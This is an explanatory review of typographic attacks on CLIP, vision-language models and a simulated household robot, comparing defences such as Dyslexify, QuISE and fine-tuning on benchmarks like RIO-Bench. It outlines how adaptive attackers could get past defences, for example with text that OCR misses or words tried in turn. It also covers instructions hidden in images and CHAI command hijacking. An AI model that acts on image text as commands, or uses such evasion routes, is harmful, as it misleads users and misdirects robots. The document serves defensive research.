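Defense-Prefix and the spelling projection were about equally effective overall with OpenAI's model. Of the 1,281 photographs in the three sets, the model classified 773 correctly with Defense-Prefix and 770 with the projection, compared with 691 with PAINT and 601 without a defence. The projection did best on Disentangling, the set its developers collected. Defense-Prefix is the better choice because it lowers clean accuracy by less than one point, while the projection lowers it by 12.

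With the LAION model, the differences between Defense-Prefix and Dyslexify are too small to show which is better. Both raised accuracy on clean ImageNet-100 pictures by about half a point, while the random-direction method lowered it by 0.6 points. Model size makes a larger difference. On Disentangling, Defense-Prefix raised ViT-bigG's accuracy from 48.3% to 50.0%, while the random-direction method raised it to 72.8%.

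Liu and colleagues also made a test set by using an image-editing model to add wrong category names to photographs as neon signs, billboards, speech balloons and other realistic lettering. Averaged over five model sizes, accuracy was 57.7% without a defence, 70.1% with Defense-Prefix, 72.8% with Dyslexify and 77.0% with the random-direction method. Head ablation therefore also helps with lettering that doesn't look like a sticky note.

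Switching to another model can help as much as any of these defences. Lu and colleagues tested Dyslexify on the handwritten notes in SCAM, where it raised the accuracy of a LAION-trained ViT-B/16 by 18.8 points to 89.0%. In the SCAM paper's tests, a multilingual SigLIP model with the same architecture scored 89.7% without any defence.

### Blurring or replacing the text

A defence can also edit the image instead of the model. Hufe and colleagues found that blurring detected text protected CLIP better than removing attention heads did. Doing both was no better than blurring alone, which suggests that blurring had already removed most of what those heads would have passed on.

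Blurring the text in an image is an effective defence only if the blur is strong. In experiments by Lu and colleagues with two vision-language models, text attacks lowered accuracy from 88.9% on clean pictures to 57.1%. Changes that left the text readable, such as a mild blur, another font or a slight rotation, raised it only to 64.6% on average. Removing the text or changing its meaning raised it to 86.6%.

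They next tested which replacement words do the least harm. The effect depended mostly on whether the new word could answer the question. For a question about the color of a cloth, "green" is risky even if nothing in the picture is green. A word unrelated to both the question and the picture has little influence. Similarly, in zero-shot classification, a written word rarely determined the answer unless it was among the labels.

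Their defence, QuISE, uses this finding to protect models that answer questions about pictures. It needs no training and no access to the model's weights:

1. The model answers the question about the original picture.
2. The model reads the text in the picture, and an OCR program locates it.
3. The model selects the pieces of text that could influence its answer.
4. QuISE finds two replacements for each piece, both unrelated to the question and the picture, and makes two edited pictures.
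5. The model answers the question for each edited picture.
6. If the two new answers agree, QuISE uses that answer. Otherwise it keeps the original one.

Suppose a photograph shows a dog with a note that says "cat". When asked what animal is shown, the model should answer "dog" for both edited pictures, so QuISE corrects the answer to "dog". When asked what the note says, the model gives a different word for each edited picture, so QuISE keeps "cat". QuISE doesn't need to detect whether the picture has been attacked.

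Lu and colleagues tested QuISE on 8,558 attacked pictures. The recovery rate is the share of attack-caused errors that QuISE corrected. The harm rate is the share of answers that were right despite the attack and became wrong with QuISE. They also tested a prompt-only defence, in which the model checks the picture for suspicious text or logos before answering.

| Model | No defence | Inspection prompt | QuISE | Recovery | Harm |
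|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 46.8% | 52.0% | 78.0% | 73.9% | 0.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 8B | 43.8% | 46.2% | 73.3% | 75.0% | 0.5% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 33.2% | 45.2% | 63.4% | 70.3% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 72.7% | 71.9% | 85.8% | 67.9% | 0.8% |

QuISE raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 17.1% to 63.7% on the self-generated attacks, which make up more than half of the pictures, and from 89.7% to 98.6% on the handwritten notes in SCAM.

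QuISE impairs reading on clean pictures, which the low harm rate doesn't capture because it counts only attacked ones. On clean pictures with questions that require reading, Qwen2.5-VL kept about 80% of its original score. With a single edited picture and no check for agreement, it kept only 40%. Deleting the selected text instead of replacing it improved protection against attacks by 0.9 to 2.5 points, but reduced the share of the reading score retained by 37 to 42 percentage points.

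The remaining loss probably comes from questions where both edits lead to the same wrong answer. For example, if the question is whether a shop is open and the sign on its door says "open", replacing that word with either of two unrelated words could make the model answer "no" both times.

When the questions didn't require reading, QuISE never turned a right answer into a wrong one in 9,006 trials on aircraft, dishes and ImageNet-100 pictures. Its main drawback in such cases is the extra computation, since the steps above call the model at least six times for each picture that QuISE edits, compared with once without the defence.

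### When the text is the evidence

A model that ignores text will fail on pictures it can classify only by reading, such as those of juice and milk cartons. Clean accuracy on ImageNet hardly reflects this loss, so a defence that lowers that accuracy by less than one point can still be a poor choice for a supermarket.

A rough calculation shows when such a defence is worthwhile. Let $a$ be the share of pictures with misleading text and $r$ the share that CLIP can classify only by reading. If the defence raises accuracy by $g$ points on the first group and lowers it by $\ell$ points on the second, overall accuracy improves only if

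$$a\,g > r\,\ell$$

With Dyslexify, ViT-B gained 19.9 points on ImageNet-100 pictures with added words and lost 30.5 points on IIIT5K, the word recognition test. At these rates, the defence would reduce total errors only if misleading text were more than about 1.5 times as common as text that the classifier needs. For ViT-H, which gained 21.3 points and lost 12.2, the ratio would only have to exceed about 0.6. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, but a hospital might accept many small reading errors to prevent a single label from changing a diagnosis.

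Azuma and Matsui's comparison doesn't test reading, so it can't show how much reading ability PAINT or Defense-Prefix removes. Defense-Prefix leaves the encoders unchanged, so a user can include the prefix when looking for objects and leave it out when looking for words on packages. With head ablation, the user would need to keep the original model too, or switch the heads back on.

Cao and colleagues suggest pairing a text-blind image encoder with a separate OCR program, which also preserves the ability to read text. This works well if the task makes clear which result to use, as when a shop wants the brand from the label and the type of object from the picture. If the system has to combine the two results into one answer, it needs a way to determine when to rely on the words, and a misleading note could affect that choice. QuISE uses the question to make the choice, but an ordinary zero-shot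 classifier can't do this because it receives only a list of labels.

### Attackers who know the defence

A fair test of a defence should include an attacker who knows how the defence works. Cao and colleagues, Azuma and Matsui, Liu and colleagues, and Lu and colleagues report no such test, and Hufe and colleagues consider such a test infeasible for Dyslexify. The existing tests use words chosen without reference to the defended model. For example, the words in ImageNet-Atr depend partly on the mistakes of OpenAI's model, and those in Liu and colleagues' realistic set are random category names.

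Trying several words in turn could make an attack far more effective. With the random-direction method, ViT-H chose the attack word for 14.4% of the RTA-100 pictures, down from 42.0%. If an attacker could try ten words on a picture, and each had an independent 14.4% chance of success, at least one would work with a probability of

$$1 - (1 - 0.144)^{10} = 79\%$$

The true figure is probably lower, because no word will work on some pictures, and similar words tend to fail on the same pictures. Still, the success rate for one fixed word can greatly underestimate the risk from someone who can test the system repeatedly.

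The best way to attack depends on the defence. Against blurring or QuISE, an attacker could look for lettering that the model reads but the OCR program misses. They could also use logos without text, which Qraitem and colleagues found can change predictions too. Against Defense-Prefix, an attacker with a copy of the token could compute which words still score well with the prefixed labels. Against head ablation, an attacker could search for words that reach the class token through the remaining heads, a route that seems to carry much of the word's effect in ViT-G.

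A model trained on images without text should be the least vulnerable to attacks that add written words to an image, because it has barely learned to connect those words with labels. Adversarial patches could still mislead it, since they don't depend on reading.

Researchers could test a defence against a simple informed attacker by printing every wrong label in the list on each picture, one at a time and in several fonts and positions, and counting the picture as safe only if the defended model resists all of them. With 100 labels, three fonts and four positions, that is about 1,200 versions of each picture, or 1.2 million for a set the size of RTA-100. ImageNet's training set contains more pictures than this, so the test should be practical for a classifier, though QuISE would need several million calls to a much larger model.

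## Larger models and robots built on CLIP encoders

Many systems that answer questions about pictures receive those pictures through a CLIP encoder or a close relative. LLaVA, for example, joins OpenAI's ViT-L/14 to a language model. Such a large vision-language model works in three steps:

1. The image encoder turns the picture into one vector per patch.
2. A connector converts these vectors into the form in which the language model represents words.
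3. The language model receives the converted vectors together with the question and writes an answer.

In LLaVA, the connector is a small projection network. Cheng and colleagues describe other designs that use learned queries to collect information from the patches. For a 336-pixel input, ViT-L/14 produces 576 patch vectors of 1,024 numbers each, or about 590,000 numbers in total. The embedding that CLIP compares with a label has only 768 numbers.

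Larger models built on CLIP encoders usually don't use the class token. Liu and colleagues note that many of them have no trained class token and rely on the patch vectors instead. Defences such as Dyslexify, which edit only the class token, may therefore not protect these models. The edit can affect the patch vectors indirectly, because they take in information from the class token in later layers, but it doesn't remove the information already in the patches under the written word.

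The question also enters at a different point. CLIP computes a picture's embedding before comparing it with any label, so the embedding is the same whatever the user wants to know. A language model instead mixes information from the patches while it processes the question. Leaving out a constant scale, an attention head gives position $j$ the weight

$$a_j = \frac{e^{q\cdot k_j}}{\sum_m e^{q\cdot k_m}}$$

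where $k_j$ comes from the vector at that position and $q$ depends on the question. Suppose only two patches matter, one showing a dog and one showing a note. If $q \cdot k_j$ is 4 for the dog and 2 for the note, the note gets 12% of the weight. A request to read the note could reverse the two values and give it 88%. The language model can thus use or disregard the same word depending on the question, provided that it has learned to do so.

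### LLaVA and InstructBLIP in 2024

Early models had not learned this well. The wrong answers that Cheng and colleagues printed on pictures misled LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP on four kinds of question, with 1,570 pictures in all. The table shows percentage accuracy:

| Task | Printed text | LLaVA, clean | LLaVA, text added | InstructBLIP, clean | InstructBLIP, text added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
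| Recognize an object | another category | 97.8 | 35.6 | 97.8 | 66.4 |
| Name a color | another color | 89.5 | 59.5 | 86.8 | 59.5 |
| Count objects | another number | 74.4 | 40.0 | 84.2 | 58.4 |
| Commonsense reasoning | a wrong option | 88.3 | 45.7 | 83.3 | 59.4 |

The printed text affected answers to questions about color, number and reasoning, as well as object names. InstructBLIP lost less accuracy on average than LLaVA, but the two differ in both connector and training, so the comparison doesn't show which difference made InstructBLIP more robust.

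Cheng and colleagues showed CLIP and LLaVA a picture of a cat with the word "dog" on it. With simple labels, CLIP couldn't tell the animal from the word. LLaVA used the same encoder and could to some extent, so the encoder's output evidently contained information about both the animal and the word.

They tested this further on 500 ImageNet pictures by giving CLIP more informative labels. The short list had one label for the object and one for the thing named by the printed word. The longer list added versions of both that mentioned the printed word, such as an image of a cat with the word "dog" on it. The longer list improved the results by 30% for the base-sized CLIP and 58% for the large one, probably because both added labels contain the printed word, so choosing between them depends more on the object. The improvement is much larger than the 15% that Qraitem and colleagues found for prompts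 describing logos and web text, but here the experimenters knew the printed word and CLIP had only two objects to choose between.

Changing LLaVA's prompt also reduced the effect of the printed text, which had lowered accuracy by an average of 42 points over the four tasks. Asking for a detailed description of the picture before the answer cut the loss to about 18 points, and telling the model to ignore the printed text cut it to about 14. Cheng and colleagues attribute the improvement to attention shifting from the word to the rest of the picture, and illustrate this with attention maps. The description probably also helps because it gives the language model a written mention of the cat to weigh against the word "dog".

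### Reading or ignoring text in the same scene

Prompting a model to ignore text doesn't help when the question is about the text, so Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues built RIO-Bench, which asks about both objects and text in the same photographs (*Read or Ignore?*, 2025). The photographs come from TextVQA, a collection with questions about visible text, and have object labels from another project.

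For the object questions, the model chooses which of four objects is in the picture. In the attacked version, a program prints one of the wrong options on the picture, away from any original text. For the text questions, a language model writes a plausible wrong answer, such as "Go" when the right answer is "Stop", and the program prints it away from the text needed to answer the question. Waseda and colleagues excluded the nearest positions because even people might find those pictures ambiguous.

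The table gives scores on 3,166 photographs, averaged over attack strengths. The text questions are open-ended, and answers are scored by how well they agree with ten human answers.

| Model | Object, clean | Object, attacked | Text, clean | Text, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 93.5 | 73.7 | 49.5 | 45.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 92.5 | 68.3 | 54.5 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 96.9 | 65.9 | 84.6 | 78.1 |
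| Qwen3-VL 8B | 96.1 | 72.4 | 84.0 | 78.9 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 95.5 | 59.2 | 65.5 | 56.2 |
| SmolVLM 2B | 92.1 | 51.3 | 72.3 | 66.3 |

An added word lowered the object scores by 20 to 41 points but the text scores by only 4 to 9. Reading text well didn't protect the models from misleading words. The two Qwen models read far better than LLaVA-1.5 7B but lost more accuracy on the object questions.

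Printed words close in meaning to the right answer lowered scores the most. Qwen2.5-VL scored 71.5% when the printed word named something only distantly related to the object and 58.0% when it named something from the same narrow category. Lemesle and colleagues found no such effect of meaning in CLIP's zero-shot classification. The results may differ because RIO-Bench deliberately varies the relation between word and object, or because the language model makes similar alternatives harder to reject.

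Reasoning about the picture before answering had helped LLaVA in 2024 but gave mixed results here. It raised four models' object scores under attack by 6 to 15 points but lowered Qwen3-VL's from 72.4 to 64.0. It also lowered five models' scores on clean text questions, including Qwen2.5-VL's by 13 points.

### Training the encoder or the language model

Waseda and colleagues next fine-tuned the models on 16,000 examples from a separate set of photographs. Training only on object questions about attacked images nearly eliminated the errors caused by added words, but it also made the models less responsive to text. LLaVA-1.5 13B's score on text questions about clean images fell from 54.5 to 15.3. Training on equal numbers of object and text questions avoided most of this loss.

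To find out which part of the model has to change, they repeated the mixed training with only the encoder or only the language model adjustable:

| Model | Part trained | Object, clean | Object, attacked | Text, clean | Text, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | none | 93.5 | 73.7 | 49.5 | 45.1 |
| | encoder | 90.8 | 83.8 | 41.7 | 38.4 |
| | language model | 97.2 | 97.8 | 50.5 | 50.0 |
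| | both | 97.4 | 97.9 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | none | 96.9 | 65.9 | 84.6 | 78.1 |
| | encoder | 96.9 | 62.3 | 84.6 | 78.1 |
| | language model | 97.9 | 98.5 | 83.2 | 84.7 |
| | both | 98.0 | 98.5 | 84.3 | 85.3 |

Training the language model alone worked almost as well as training both the language model and the encoder. Since the first approach leaves the encoder unchanged, this is good evidence that the encoder already supplies enough information to recognize the object despite the word in the image.

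Training the encoder alone made LLaVA more robust but worse at reading, as we would expect if the model uses the same patch vectors to answer both questions. The Qwen2.5-VL result is harder to interpret because its two text scores are the same as the untrained model's, so the training may have changed the encoder too little to be a fair test.

The high scores after training may also overstate what the models learned. With both parts trained, Qwen2.5-VL scored 98.0% on clean object questions and 99.2% when the most similar wrong word was printed on the picture, so the misleading word seems to have helped. The printed word in RIO-Bench is always one of the wrong options, so a model can learn to rule out the printed option. This would help most when that option is hard to reject by sight. Scores rose from 97.9% to 98.4% and then 99.2% as the printed words became more similar to the correct answer,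 which fits this explanation.

A model that simply rejects the printed word might refuse to identify a milk carton as milk. Scores also improved on the open-ended object questions, which offer no options to rule out, but the scoring penalises answers similar to the printed word. Printing the correct name on some of the test pictures would show whether the models judge the word's relevance or simply reject it.

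### Removing text heads from the encoder

Another way to intervene is to remove the encoder's own text heads, which Liu and colleagues tried in seven vision-language models. In CLIP, they redirected attention to the class token, but this isn't possible in models without one. To find the heads, they used the top-left patch in place of the class token, because vision transformers are known to store information about the whole picture in some patches. They then set the chosen heads' output to zero at every position.

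The table gives accuracy on RIO-Bench's attacked multiple-choice questions for four of the models:

| Model | Unchanged | Text heads removed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 44.35% | 46.07% | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 70.11% | 71.69% | 1.6 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 58.24% | 58.47% | 0.2 |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 53.07% | 53.08% | 0.0 |

None of the seven averages rose by more than 1.8 points, though Liu and colleagues call the gains substantial in their abstract. The larger InternVL model gained about one correct answer in 9,500. On the photographs with handwritten notes, the same search for heads had raised CLIP's own accuracy by 8 to 36 points. The intervention did little harm on clean pictures, where scores changed by between −0.3 and +0.6 points.

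The patch vectors may explain the difference. Zeroing a head stops it from moving text information between positions, but the patches under the word may already represent the word by then, and the language model can use them directly. The top-left patch may also be a poor substitute for the class token, in which case the search would have missed some of the important heads. Removing randomly chosen patches under the word, or all of them, would help distinguish between these explanations.

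Westerhoff and colleagues tried a more robust encoder in LLaVA, but this also failed to make the model more robust. Neither experiment rules out an effective defence in the encoder, but both suggest that a defence's success with CLIP's classifier is weak evidence that it will work in a larger model.

The encoder could also receive the question along with the picture. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an encoder that takes a written instruction, and tests it on ImageNet pictures with the name of a wrong category in the middle. An instruction to ignore the text made the encoder more robust, while other instructions made its output emphasize the text. Such an encoder can produce a different result for each question, but a system would have to encode the picture again whenever the instruction changed.

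### Two layers of text

A question can help only if the model can extract the information needed to answer it. İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues tested this in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026) with 300 pictures that each contain two texts of the same length in the same place. Thin, sharp outlines form one text and soft shading forms the other. In one picture, the outlines spell "SORRY ROBOT" and the shading spells "HAPPY HUMAN".

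Ten people read the pictures without a time limit, and so did six models: two each from the GPT-5.6, Gemini and Claude families. One prompt simply asked for all the text. A second explained the two layers and told the model to disregard the outlines when reading the shading. The table shows the percentage of texts transcribed exactly, with the range over the six models:

| Picture size and prompt | Outlined text | Shaded text |
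|---|---|---|
| 512 pixels, people | 99.7 | 96.3 |
| 512 pixels, models, simple prompt | 80.3–98.7 | 0 |
| 512 pixels, models, detailed prompt | 94.0–99.7 | 0–1.0 |
| 64 pixels, people | 0 | 98.7 |
| 64 pixels, models, simple prompt | 0 | 93.7–100 |

At the larger size, the models read the outlined text almost as well as people did but hardly ever read the shaded text. The detailed prompt made several models produce a second text more often. They occasionally got a few letters right, but the second text was usually unrelated to the shading.

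Shrinking the picture removed the thin outlines, and the same models then read the shaded letters easily, so the problem seems to arise when sharp outlines are also present. İncidelen and colleagues suggest that the models prioritize fine, sharp detail. They did not test the shaded text without the outlines at 512 pixels, which would have shown whether the outlines cause the problem or large, soft letters are hard to read even without them.

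All six models are closed, so the experiment can't show whether the encoder loses the shaded text or the language model fails to use it. Training a linear probe on the patch vectors of an open model could distinguish the two. As a simple precaution, people who process stamped or watermarked documents can submit each page at two sizes and compare the results. The pictures all use one font style, so real stamps and watermarks may cause less trouble.

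### A household robot

When a robot uses CLIP to recognize objects, a written word can also determine what the robot does. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) placed printed labels in simulated homes where a robot had to find a named object, pick it up and carry it to another place. Each label named the object the robot was looking for, such as "cup", and lay on a surface along the robot's expected path, closer to the starting point than the real object.

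The standard version of this robot uses a detector called DETIC to find and name objects. Iranmanesh and Liu kept DETIC for finding them but added CLIP to decide which one was the goal, in order to imitate other robots that rely on CLIP. The modified robot works as follows:

1. DETIC outlines the objects in view.
2. CLIP computes the similarity between the goal's name and a cropped picture of each object.
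3. If the highest similarity is above 0.28, the robot marks that object as the goal on a three-dimensional map.
4. The robot goes to the marked place and picks up the object there.

This is closer to image search than to classification. With no labels in the scene, the wrong objects scored 0.17 to 0.25 and the right ones 0.28 to 0.30. Iranmanesh and Liu argue that no threshold can exclude the label without also excluding the goal, since both match the same text about equally well. OpenAI's model averaged a similarity of 0.317 in the typed-word tests, which supports their argument.

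Even without an attack, the robot completed just ten of 1,199 tasks and failed only at the final placement in another 49. Iranmanesh and Liu tested the attack on these 59 tasks so that they could attribute a wrong pick to the label.

| Result without the label | Tasks | Wrong object picked up with the label | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 10 | 7 | 70.0% |
| Failed only at placement | 49 | 33 | 67.3% |
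| Total | 59 | 40 | 67.8% |

The robot acted on its mistake. In seven tasks it delivered the wrong object to the destination, and in 33 it carried the wrong object there but again failed to put it down. In the other 19 tasks the label made no difference, apparently because the robot never saw it clearly enough.

In 37 of the 40 cases, the "wrong object" was the label itself. In the other three, the robot picked up a knife in front of the label, because the cropped picture of the knife included the word behind it. The simulator lets the robot pick up anything within reach without modelling contact, so a real gripper might not be able to lift a flat label. The knives are the more worrying result for a real home, but three cases are too few to estimate how often this would happen.

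The 67.8% figure has a margin of error of about 12 points either way as an estimate for similar tasks. The position of the labels also favored the attack. Iranmanesh and Liu report no runs with blank labels or unrelated words, which would have measured how much of the effect comes from reading. However, another explanation is unlikely because no ordinary object's score reached the threshold.

The error stayed in the robot's map, and the robot sometimes explored for several seconds after seeing the label, then returned to the marked place without checking the object again. As remedies, Iranmanesh and Liu propose confirming an object from several angles, treating objects with printed text as uncertain, and running CLIP again just before the robot picks something up. Running CLIP again would probably help little against their own attack, because the label was still in view at that moment and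 CLIP would likely make the same error. Confirming from several angles has a similar weakness if the word is legible from all of them. Treating objects with printed text as uncertain is more promising, but the robot would then need another way to recognize bottles and boxes with their names on them.

### Misread objects and followed instructions

Iranmanesh and Liu report that an attack called CHAI succeeded in more than 87% of trials with real robotic vehicles and up to 95.5% of trials in which a drone tracked an object. These rates are not comparable with the 67.8% for a plain label because CHAI's developers optimized both the wording and the appearance of the signs. Hufe and colleagues' medical tests, on skin lesions, differ from the robot tests because they used a CLIP classifier without a language model.

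People have also used text in pictures to give instructions to vision-language models. A model that follows such an instruction may have perceived everything correctly, including that the text is only part of the picture. In that case, the error is that the language model treats the text as a command. This differs from calling an apple an iPod because of a note, which is an error of perception that starts in the encoder.

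The household robot's error was of the first kind, because the user gave all the instructions and the label only changed which object matched them. RIO-Bench also measures only the first kind. CHAI stands for "command hijacking", so its success rates may partly reflect the second kind.

Better perception therefore doesn't stop a model from following instructions written in an image, and more accurate reading could even make the problem worse by letting the model understand longer text. A model that must read signs and documents can't ignore text, so it has to use the words as information about the scene while taking instructions only from the user.
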